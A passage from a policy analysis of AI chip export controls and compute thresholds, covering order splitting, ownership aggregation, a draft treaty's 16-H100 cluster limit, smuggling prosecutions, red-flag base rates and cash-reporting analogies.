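Order splitting works whenever adding another order, company or beneficial owner costs the buyer less than complying with the limit. An extra order costs almost nothing. Suppose an extra company costs $10,000 to set up and run for a year. D needs three more shell companies, for $30,000, which adds less than 0.2% to the price of its 600 H100s, about $18 million. A second beneficial owner is much harder to obtain, because D's owner would have to give up control of the chips or find someone willing to pose as the owner.

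With a lower limit, D needs more companies, but this comparison barely changes. At 50 H100s per company, D would need twelve companies, and the eleven additional ones would cost $110,000, or 0.6% of the price of the chips. D would also have to make its orders smaller, since each now contains 60 chips. Changing the unit does far more to prevent splitting than lowering the limit.

### Adding up purchases by owner

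To count by beneficial owner, someone has to collect more than any seller holds:

- the TPP and date of each purchase, from every seller
- the owners of each buying company, up to the people at the top
- an identifier for each owner that stays the same across sellers and countries
- later sales and disposals, if the limit applies to what an owner holds and not to what it buys in a year.

BIS already receives some of this information. In the five countries, a supplier has to apply for a licence or, for American companies, send a monthly report. The monthly reports contain the ultimate parent, the quantity and the TPP, which is enough for BIS to add up one group's purchases from different suppliers. Elsewhere many sales need neither a licence nor a report, so BIS cannot add them up. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports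 and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That could give Malaysia a separate total to compare with the suppliers' reports.

However, a company's ultimate parent is not always its beneficial owner. Suppose a man in Shanghai personally owns four companies in Singapore, with no holding company above them. Each company is its own ultimate parent, so adding up chips by ultimate parent would treat them as four buyers, while adding them up by beneficial owner would treat them as one.

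The same case shows that law firms disagree about who is restricted. Most describe a test based on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, which would not restrict the four Singaporean companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a wider test that includes companies that Chinese individuals own or control, which would restrict all four. BIS seems to have had both tests in mind. Its guidance of May 2026 (BIS (2026)) uses the headquarters test. Under the November rule, data centres should also check for "direct or indirect ownership or control", so that a company cannot escape the restrictions through a restructuring or spin-off.

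Suppliers rarely deal with the final users, so they depend on the data centres for this information. If a data centre cannot or will not say enough about its customers, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The supplier therefore has a reason to ask, but it cannot check the answer. For example, D could name a front person as the owner of each company, and counting chips by owner would then give no higher a total than counting them by company.

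Counting chips by site can help when their owners are hidden. D's four companies can each have a different front person, but their 600 H100s still have to be installed somewhere. If all the chips are in one data centre, or in several linked ones, a total by site would include them all, even if nobody had identified the owner. It would also combine the chips of unrelated tenants, so a large shared data centre would exceed a low limit even if every customer was small. The November rule avoids most of this problem by counting only what restricted companies use.

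But the November rule does not add up one customer's rentals across unrelated providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten cloud companies in different countries. Each provider would supply about 11 million TPP, which is below the limit, but the customer would have 7,000 H100s. If the customer connected them for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but the providers might not know they were connected. BIS could see all 7,000 only if every provider reported its restricted customers, including those below the limit.

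E buys cards for resale and somebody else pays for them, so adding up purchases by owner would assign the 3,000 cards to E's owner, not to the person who pays and may end up controlling them. Suppose that person instead ordered 300 cards through each of ten resellers with different owners. Each order, and each reseller's total, would be about 127 H100-equivalents, below a limit of 200. Linking the orders would require the name of the payer or the final user.

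A rule that counts the total number of gaming cards each owner has could leave out orders of fewer than, say, ten cards, so that shops would not have to identify most private buyers. Someone who wanted 3,000 cards could still buy nine at a time, but would have to place 334 separate orders without any shop noticing the repeat purchases, and then bring the cards together.

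## A draft treaty that sets the limit at 16 chips

US export rules have set their quantity limits at hundreds of chips or more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Their draft treaty is meant to stop everyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

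The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in nearly every other country. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without approval. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are to check compliance. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and they call its numbers best guesses.

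### What counts as a cluster

The treaty would apply to every "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (253,184 TPP) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same task. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so ordinary people should not create a cluster by accident.

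The limit applies to a cluster of chips regardless of who owns them. One of the draft's examples is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. If three university departments each bought one of these servers, the building's 24 chips would exceed the limit even though no department's would. The draft is inconsistent about clusters of exactly 16 chips, such as two of these servers, because its definition covers clusters above 16 and its exemption covers those below 16.

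Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they count any chip that someone could configure to train or run AI. They leave the precise definition to an annex. Gaming cards would probably count, so the treaty would exempt only small numbers of them, whereas Aarne and Petrie suggest exempting the whole class.

### Above and below the line

Owners of a covered cluster would have to declare it to their government. Within 120 days, each government would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. The government would update the register at least every 90 days.

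The chips would also have to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could usually stay where they are, but owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, though they would still own them. Moving the chips again would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction.

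The treaty would still place some restrictions on owners of smaller sets of chips. The chips could stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them into a cluster, rotates them between sites to avoid monitoring or uses them for banned training.

Governments would have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, a threshold that three RTX 5090s exceed but two don't. Another article requires tracking of all new AI chips until they are installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, this would prevent a university from buying new chips for its own server room. Scher and colleagues probably don't intend that, because they write in their commentary that the draft doesn't require every sale to be registered.

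The exemption also does not cover what the owner trains on the chips. Eight H100s reach 10^22 operations in about 15 days. For a longer run, the university would have to submit its training code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The plan for carrying out the treaty would require location tracking on any chip that receives a performance or security update, no matter how few chips the owner has. An owner could avoid this requirement only by going without updates.

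### Why the limit is so low

The main reason is how long a banned training run would take. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and reach half their theoretical speed. For 16 H100s, that gives:

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At this speed, a run reaches 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Owners of undeclared chips could therefore easily do the small runs that the treaty allows, but would find a banned run "somewhat impractical". The calculation does not require a limit of exactly 16. A limit of 32 would allow a banned run in one year, and a limit of 100 in 117 days.

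Scher and colleagues also wanted the limit to spare individuals, and they note that nobody would exceed it by accident with "a few old gaming consoles". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few people own that many.

One reason they did not set a lower limit is that small clusters are hard to find. They expect governments to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. Even a limit of 16 may be too ambitious. The treaty gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster, but its implementation plan allows two years for those with between 16 and 100 chips. They still think the limit may have to fall to 8.

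Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's total, so small, old holdings don't become less dangerous when factories produce millions of new chips. This is the right measure for a ban on training, because a hidden cluster can train the same model however many chips other people own.

### The limit in gaming cards

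An RTX 4090 has 5,285 TPP, so the computing limit is:

253,184 ÷ 5,285 = 47.9 cards

A set of 48 cards therefore exceeds that limit. Each card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 54 cards to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. A cluster is covered if it exceeds either limit, so the lower number of cards applies.

That figure is in some doubt because the draft also defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At the precision common in training, the H100 still reaches this speed, but the RTX 4090 reaches only about 165 trillion. By that measure, it would take 96 cards to exceed the computing limit, but only 54 to exceed the memory limit.

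The next table uses TPP for computing power and shows how many chips or cards exceed each limit.

| Product | Memory each | Exceeds computing limit | Exceeds memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 rebuilt with more memory | 48 GB | 48 | 27 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 38 | 41 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 17 | 10 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 | 8 |

The memory limit matters most for the rebuilt RTX 4090s that Chinese workshops sell, since 27 of them are enough to reach it. It also covers small groups of H200s, which calculate no faster than H100s but have more memory.

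The last row could cause trouble for universities. Manufacturers commonly sell data-centre chips in servers of eight. A server with eight H100s has half the permitted computing power, but one with eight B200s exceeds both limits. A laboratory that replaced its H100 server with a B200 server of the same size would have to declare the new server and probably move it to a shared site.

### Four buyers under the treaty

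The table applies the treaty to four of the invented buyers. The times assume that each buyer's chips work together as efficiently as H100s in one cluster, so the real time for the gaming cards would be longer.

| Buyer | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Covered cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one gaming card | 0.4 | 76 years | no |
| B: university, 8 H100s | 8 | 4 years | no, unless the building has other chips |
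| C: studio, 200 gaming cards | 85 | 138 days | yes |
| D: hidden owners, 600 H100s in ten orders | 600 | 19 days | yes |

D could not avoid the limit by splitting its purchase into ten orders, because the treaty counts the chips in a cluster, not in an order. Even a single order of 60 H100s is well above the limit.

The rendering studio would bear a heavier burden than any other harmless buyer. Even if its cards were spread across the computers on its artists' desks, they would count together because they are all in one building. The studio would have to move them to a shared site, and its artists would have to work remotely. Rendering would still be legal, and the draft allows different checks for clusters unlikely to do AI work, but those clusters would still have to be declared.

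Shops could have a similar problem. The definition does not require the chips to be in use, so 38 boxed RTX 5090s in a stockroom could count as a covered cluster. A workable treaty would need an exception for unsold stock and a way to check that the stock is unsold.

The November 2026 export limit of 12 million TPP is about 47 times as high as the treaty's. A company with that much computing power could complete a training run banned by the treaty in about 15 days. The export rule allows this because it is meant to restrict companies from certain countries, whereas the treaty would stop training at that scale everywhere, including in the United States and China. A laboratory in Ohio with 17 H100s would have to declare them under the treaty, but export controls don't apply to chips that stay in the country. Countries outside the treaty would have no allowance, because members would normally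 refuse to sell them any AI chips.

A treaty that allows larger training runs can also exempt owners of many more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with two other proposals for international agreements, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Both ban training only above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit. *A Narrow Path* would start regulating computing facilities at 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^18, or roughly 1,000.

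### If the limit has to fall

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability to a third each year. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall just as fast:

| Years from now | H100-equivalents | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 48 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 |

The decline could be much faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of progress between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the highest rate, the limit would fall below a single RTX 4090 in less than a year. Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, thinks governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

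Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable. They would instead restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The exemption for gamers therefore depends on these restrictions, and if they failed, governments would have to extend the treaty to smaller owners or accept more risk. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately for security reasons, but after 30 days the change would need approval from the United States and China.

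Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips would still work under a lower limit, because the record starts at the factory and does not depend on the size of the final cluster. Enforcement would cost more, though, and it would be easier to steal enough chips in transit to exceed the limit.

Hidden facilities get much harder to find as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and hotels. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning resembles equipment found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

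The treaty's 16-chip limit is about a sixth of the smallest cluster size examined. To find clusters as small as 16 chips, governments would have to rely on sales records, declarations and informants. That is a strong reason to record small sales of data-centre chips from the start, even if the buyers face no further duties. If tracking of new chips works, governments need to search for hidden existing chips only once, when they join the agreement.

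These findings do not apply to gaming cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis and which are sold through thousands of shops.

Training spread over many sites weakens any limit counted per site, because each site can stay below it while the total is large. A register that adds up each owner's chips across all sites is less affected. If D divided its 600 H100s among 38 sites, no site would have more than 16, but such a register would still show 600 under one owner, unless D used other people as fronts. The treaty's register lists covered clusters, not owners, so governments would have to calculate owners' totals from sales records.

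### Cloud access, shared data centres and buy-back

Governments could also try to keep the number of small owners low. Barnett recommends limits on selling AI chips directly to small buyers, and promoting cloud access instead, so that the chips stay in a small number of large data centres. This is the opposite of a small-buyer exemption, since a large cloud company could buy chips that a university could not. He does not define a small buyer. He argues for acting early because governments may be unable to reverse the spread of chips to many owners.

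Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer incentives. They suggest tax breaks or infrastructure support for universities and start-ups that place their chips in large data centres. Governments could also provide cheap shared computing so that these institutions would not need their own chips. Under the MIRI treaty, governments could also buy chips outright, or offer benefits such as subsidised electricity to owners who keep their chips at a monitored site. They could buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them.

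The cost to a university depends on how much it uses the chips. Suppose that eight H100s cost $240,000 to buy, or $2.50 per chip-hour to rent. Renting all eight for 12,000 hours would cost as much as buying them. Over four years, buying is cheaper if the chips are busy more than about a third of the time. The owner's spending on electricity, cooling and staff would raise that threshold. Renting may therefore save money for a group that trains models occasionally, but would cost more for one that runs simulations day and night.

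The limit would also cause problems besides expense. A hospital laboratory may need to keep patient data on its own premises, and researchers who study the hardware need physical access to it. A start-up may have to rent from a company that competes with it. Small cloud companies would suffer most, because their business depends on owning chips, and restricting sales to them would strengthen the largest providers.

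Cloud access is also worse for privacy than a sales record. When a university buys a chip, the register gets one entry, but a cloud provider's billing records cover every hour of use. If the university put its own chips in a shared data centre, it would keep ownership and perhaps more control over its software, though inspectors could still enter the building.

For these reasons, incentives are easier to justify than a ban on small sales, but they work mainly on owners with nothing to hide. The university might accept a tax break for moving its server, while D would probably refuse any offer that required it to reveal its owners. Scher and colleagues therefore think voluntary schemes cannot give rival governments enough assurance. The schemes would still reduce the number of harmless small clusters, so inspectors would have fewer places to check.

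## Buyer identity and payment as warning signs in chip smuggling

A limit on chips or computing power applies equally to a smuggler and a university that buy the same hardware. To tell them apart, BIS expects sellers to look for red flags, such as a buyer that won't name its parent company, and to find an innocent explanation before going ahead with the sale. BIS also forbids sellers to "self-blind", so they can't protect themselves by not asking.

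### The official red flags

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long had know-your-customer guidance for exporters of all kinds of goods, as a supplement to its export regulations. A December 2024 rule added eight red flags, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In May 2025, BIS published 11 more for advanced AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The table shows examples from both sets of guidance.

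| What the seller looks at | AI chips, May 2025 | All goods, standing guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | The buyer has little online presence, won't disclose its headquarters or parent, or shares an address with a sanctioned party | The buyer has little business background or won't explain what the goods are for |
| Order and product | The buyer's purchases have risen sharply since October 2022, or its data centre can't show that it has enough power, cooling and space | The goods don't suit the buyer's business, or the buyer declines routine installation and maintenance |
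| Payment | none | The buyer offers cash for an expensive item that sellers normally supply on credit |
| Delivery | The final address is unknown, or the recipient is a freight company | Delivery dates are vague, the route is unusual or a freight company is the final destination |

Some of the flags for AI chips apply to many honest buyers. One covers customers who received no exported advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another covers customers who had received them before then but whose imports later rose significantly. Only a customer whose purchases stayed flat or fell avoids both. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a rush for AI chips, so these two flags probably cover most of the industry.

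The question about power and cooling is more useful, because an honest data centre can answer it easily. Buyer D's 600 H100s would fill 75 servers, which draw up to about 750 kilowatts before cooling. A company that plans to run the servers has an electricity contract and a building, while one that plans to ship them elsewhere may have neither.

BIS also exempts small buyers from one of its flags. A home address with no other place of use counts against the customer only if the number of chips is inconsistent with personal use. A gamer who orders one RTX 5090 to a flat does not raise this flag, but an order for 3,000 does. BIS does not say how many chips are too many for personal use.

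BIS recommends that sellers ask new customers for a business licence, the date of incorporation, the ownership structure and a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. A data centre should confirm in writing that it can run the servers, and ideally the seller or an independent auditor should visit it. A buyer's unwillingness to confirm these details may itself be a red flag.

BIS made part of this more binding in November 2026. One of the 11 flags in the 2025 guidance was a cloud company that couldn't confirm its users were not headquartered in China. Under the new rule on remote access to more than 12 million TPP, if a data centre refuses to confirm this, the exporter has to resolve the refusal before proceeding. The exporter must also tell the data centre to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance, according to National Law Review.

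A data centre may have innocent reasons to refuse to show a chip supplier its customer list. Its contracts may promise customers confidentiality, or the supplier may also sell to its competitors. An independent auditor could read the list and confirm how much computing power restricted companies use, without giving the supplier any names.

### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

The headquarters test that decides which data-centre customers are restricted also applies to chip buyers. Exporting advanced chips requires a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is headquartered in China or another restricted country, even if the chips are going to Singapore or Germany.

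The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this test in November 2023. In January 2025 it moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, which it later declined to enforce. Sellers then asked whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Data centres acting in good faith could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

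To apply the test, a seller has to trace the ownership of every customer, wherever the customer operates. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, advises exporters to analyze their customers' ultimate beneficial owners. It also advises companies that may have broken the rule to consider reporting themselves.

Like the Chip Security Act, the test doesn't apply to sales inside the United States, so a Chinese-owned company in California can buy chips from an American supplier without an export licence. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The later sale abroad may need a licence, but the original supplier is no longer involved.

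The ownership test also can't detect a smuggler whose company really does belong to an American.

### Hao Global: an American company with no business

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

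Hsu founded the company in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, when he began buying chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Its office was a vacant suite, and its first deal was for $10.8 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, a local report drawing on court documents. The chief federal prosecutor in Houston called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

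A supplier that visited the office or asked for accounts could have seen that this buyer had no evident use for $10.8 million of AI chips. It is unclear whether the supplier did either. BIS published its list of warning signs for AI chips only in the last month of the scheme, but it had already advised sellers in its standing guidance to be wary of a customer with little business background.

Two of the checks that BIS recommends would have favoured Hao Global. It was incorporated well before October 2022, and its owner was a US citizen. Hsu also acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence. Such an acknowledgement helps prosecutors show that the buyer knew the rules, but it doesn't stop a buyer who is willing to lie.

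The payments were a strong warning sign, though perhaps not to the supplier. Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, some of it from a logistics company in Hong Kong, and paid the supplier about $53 million. If Hao Global paid from its own account, the supplier saw a customer paying its own bill. Only the bank would have seen where Hao Global got the money, and banks can report suspicious transfers to the government.

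### Supermicro: alleged insiders at the seller

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer Supermicro, and Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, had a company in Southeast Asia order servers that were really for Chinese customers. Supermicro is not a defendant. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which does not give the method of payment.

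The third defendant, contractor Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

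If the allegations are true, red flags were of limited use because some of the people best placed to notice them were part of the scheme. The seller's compliance team, which did not know about the scheme, required evidence that the Southeast Asian company was the end user, and the defendants allegedly gave the team false documents.

Servers kept in storage were one warning sign the team could still look for. In August 2025, Supermicro audited a warehouse that the customer had rented. Expensive servers lose value quickly and earn nothing in storage, so the auditors had a reason to ask where the customer would run them and whether that site had enough power. An honest customer might have stored servers because its building was delayed, but it could have shown the auditors that building.

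### The Thai order: a sale that failed

The red flags worked in another case, which so far consists only of allegations. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company in October 2023, claiming to act for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and he signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there.

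English paid more than $20 million of the price in January 2024. That month he asked the seller to add Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng to an email exchange about the compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

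The decisive evidence here came from outside the buyer's control. Kelly had earlier told English in a group chat that "they" needed details of his company's customers and revenue, and English allegedly replied that he had already faked them. But the chip maker's own enquiries in Thailand were harder to satisfy.

In April 2024 English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller for a second Thai company. A register that added up orders by company would have shown two separate buyers, but recording who placed each order would have connected them.

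### What exemptions would have let through

The case against Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, includes a smaller order of 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Prosecutors charged him in October 2026 with helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million to China. He has not been convicted.

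The reports give prices and server numbers, so the chip counts here are estimates. With eight chips per server, as is common, Lui's order contained 216 H100s at about $35,000 each. At the same price, Hao Global's first deal was for about 300 chips. The 600 servers in the Thai order would have held 4,800 controlled chips.

| Exempt orders below | Lui, 216 chips | Hao Global, about 300 | Thai order, 4,800 |
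|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | checked | checked | checked |
| 200 chips | checked | checked | checked |
| 1,700 chips | exempt | exempt | checked |

An exemption for orders below 200 chips would therefore have exempted none of the three orders, while a limit as high as the 2025 yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s would have exempted two. But Lui's order was only just above 200 chips, and would have been exempt if split into orders of 13 and 14 servers. Applying the limit to each shipment instead of each order would be weaker still. In February 2025 federal agents stopped a shipment of only 32 chips in the Hao Global case, according to Covering Katy News.

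The Supermicro case can't go in the table, because the Justice Department gives only totals. At Lui's price, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 H100s. A limit on each buyer's yearly total would easily have caught that, if reaching it triggered a check by someone outside the seller.

An exemption for established firms would have done worse, though how much worse depends on how "established" is defined. Hao Global would qualify if a firm only had to be old, but not if its accounts had to show several years of real business. A history of chip purchases is a poor test because a smuggler can build one up. By spring 2025, the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case had allegedly been buying for months, and prosecutors say at least $510 million in servers went to China between late April and mid-May.

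An American headquarters is not enough either. On paper, a company like Hao Global would qualify for the November 2026 rule's exemption for American buyers in the five countries. The exemption would remove the check before the sale, though the monthly reports would still record the sale.

Investigators are more likely to find careless smugglers than careful ones, so an exemption that looks safe when tested against known cases may still miss a careful smuggler. A smuggler with a real data centre, patient owners and plausible customers may raise none of the official red flags, and the exemption could then end tracking of that buyer's chips.

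### Why most flagged buyers would be harmless

Red flags can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because smugglers are rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 people and companies buy chips or gaming cards, and that 100 of them are risky. Sellers use signals that catch 90% of the risky buyers and wrongly flag 1% of the others:

- correct flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false flags: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

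Fewer than one in a hundred flagged buyers is risky. If checking each one takes five hours, sellers and officials would spend about 50,000 hours to find 90 risky buyers, which is a year's work for nearly 30 employees. Many shops would refuse the sale instead, since an hour of an employee's time could use up much of the profit on one graphics card. Thousands of gamers would then be turned away because of, say, a new address.

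A threshold based on chip type or quantity reduces the number of harmless buyers that sellers check for warning signs. Suppose sellers check only those who buy a data-centre chip or at least ten gaming cards. In this example, 10,000 buyers meet the threshold, including 95 of the 100 risky ones.

| | All buyers | Only buyers above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Risky buyers among them | 100 | 95 |
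| Correct flags | 90 | about 86 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 46% |

The line removes 99% of the false flags, but also about four correct ones. Nearly one flagged buyer in two is now risky, so a careful check is worth the seller's time, even though the signals are no better than before.

The improvement depends on few risky buyers staying below the line. If 40 of the 100 split their orders to do so, only 54 correct flags remain. It also depends on harmless large buyers triggering the signals as rarely as other harmless buyers. A harmless new AI company can look suspicious if it has fast-growing orders, a sparse website and foreign investors. If sellers wrongly flag 10% of the harmless buyers above the line, there are about 990 false flags and only 8% of all flags are correct. Signals that most growing companies trigger, such as a sharp rise in purchases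 since 2022, could raise the false-flag rate toward that level.

Requiring two signals also helps if they are independent. Checking all the buyers for a second, equally accurate signal and flagging only those with both would leave 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones. But real signals tend to occur together. A start-up often has a recent registration, a shared office and almost no website, so these three red flags may be little more evidence than one.

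### What the method of payment indicates

A signal's strength depends on how much more often it occurs among risky buyers than among harmless ones. In the example above, the ratio is 90. No payment method is likely to come close to that, because harmless buyers also pay in unusual ways.

BIS's standing guidance treats a customer as suspicious if they pay "cash", meaning outright, for an expensive item that the seller would normally finance. A smuggler may do this to avoid a lender's questions. But start-ups often have investors' money and no credit history, and sellers of scarce chips may insist on advance payment, so for large orders, paying outright is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence when the buyer has no visible source of money, as with Hao Global.

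Someone who pays cash for a gaming card may have no bank account, may be spending savings or may simply want privacy. A buyer who collects many cards could use cash to stop shops from connecting the purchases, so it is a stronger warning sign when the order is large or the same person keeps returning. Few smugglers would try to pay cash for a server order worth millions, because it would look so strange. Neither physical cash nor cryptocurrency appears in the accounts of the four cases.

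A cryptocurrency payment warrants questions mainly because it can hide who the payer is, and a seller usually cannot tell from a payment address whether the money belongs to the customer. Still, a former mining company may hold most of its money in cryptocurrency, and a buyer in a country with unreliable banks may find it the easiest way to pay abroad. Many cryptocurrencies also record all transfers on a public ledger, which can make a payment easier for investigators to trace than banknotes. A payment through an exchange that has checked the customer's identity is much less suspicious.

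Payment by a third party is potentially the most informative warning sign, because whoever pays may also control the chips. But it is common in ordinary purchases. Leasing companies buy servers for their clients, parent companies pay for their subsidiaries, a foundation may pay for a university's hardware, and parents pay for their children's graphics cards.

The payer's relationship to the buyer therefore matters more than whether they differ. Suppose that 1% of the buyers above the line are risky, and that a third party pays in 30% of risky purchases and 10% of harmless ones. Third-party payment then raises the chance that a buyer is risky from 1% to about 3%. Now suppose that the payer is a foreign company with no documented connection to the buyer, which happens in 20% of risky purchases and 0.2% of harmless ones. This raises the chance from 1% to about 50%. These figures are invented,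 but they show why a seller should ask for the lease or the ownership chart before becoming suspicious.

Such a question would clearly apply to Buyer E, the reseller whose order somebody else pays for. But none of BIS's 11 flags for AI chips concerns payment, so a seller using only that list would need some other reason to notice E. The seller would also see no third-party payment if the money went to E first, as the transfers from China went to Hao Global. Sellers could ask large customers for proof of where their money comes from, but that would be a heavy demand on a studio buying a few dozen cards.

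### Nationality as a proxy

The headquarters test concerns companies, and it would be a mistake for a seller to turn it into suspicion of Chinese customers or people with Chinese names. The Justice Department and Covering Katy News give the citizenship of nine people charged in the Hao Global, Supermicro and Thai cases and in two prosecutions related to Hao Global. Four are American, two are Taiwanese, one is Canadian and two are Chinese, so a seller that looked only for Chinese citizens would have missed seven of them.

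It would also have flagged many harmless people. Suppose that 30,000 of the million buyers in the earlier example are Chinese citizens, and that they include 22 of the 100 risky buyers, roughly the same proportion as among the nine defendants. Flagging all 30,000 would catch those 22, about one for every 1,400 people flagged. Most of the others would be students, researchers, engineers and gamers. A US shop that turned people away because of their ethnicity could also break civil-rights law.

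Smugglers could easily evade screening by nationality by having someone with a different passport place the order. Asking who owns the buying company, where the chips will run and who pays takes more work, but is harder to evade and treats customers of every nationality alike.

The rules may make this distinction harder to keep. Jones Day reads the November 2026 rule as also restricting companies that Chinese individuals own. If that is right, sellers have to ask about owners' nationality, and a Canadian start-up with a Chinese founder might need a licence that its competitors do not. Limiting the question to purchases large enough to matter would at least mean that sellers don't have to ask it of someone buying a single card.

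## What bank reporting of cash shows about published thresholds

In *OHGOOD*, Jones suggests that the designers of a chip register could learn from anti-money-laundering rules. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1972, so there are decades of evidence on how customers, banks and police respond to a published threshold. Much of that evidence comes from *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

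### Automatic reports and reports based on judgement

A bank has to file a currency transaction report whenever somebody deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it suspects wrongdoing. The report gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the person who carried out the transaction, and identifies anyone they acted for. Banks send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency whose database investigators can search.

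A suspicious-activity report, which Congress authorised in 1992, depends on the bank's judgement. An employee has to notice that a transaction may involve a crime and explain why in writing. These reports also cover transactions too small for an automatic report.

Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million automatic reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

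Shops also have to report cash payments above $10,000, and businesses filed about 420,000 of those reports. Five RTX 5090s at their launch price cost $9,995 before tax, so a shop that sells six for cash must report the sale, but it doesn't have to report a bank transfer for any number of them.

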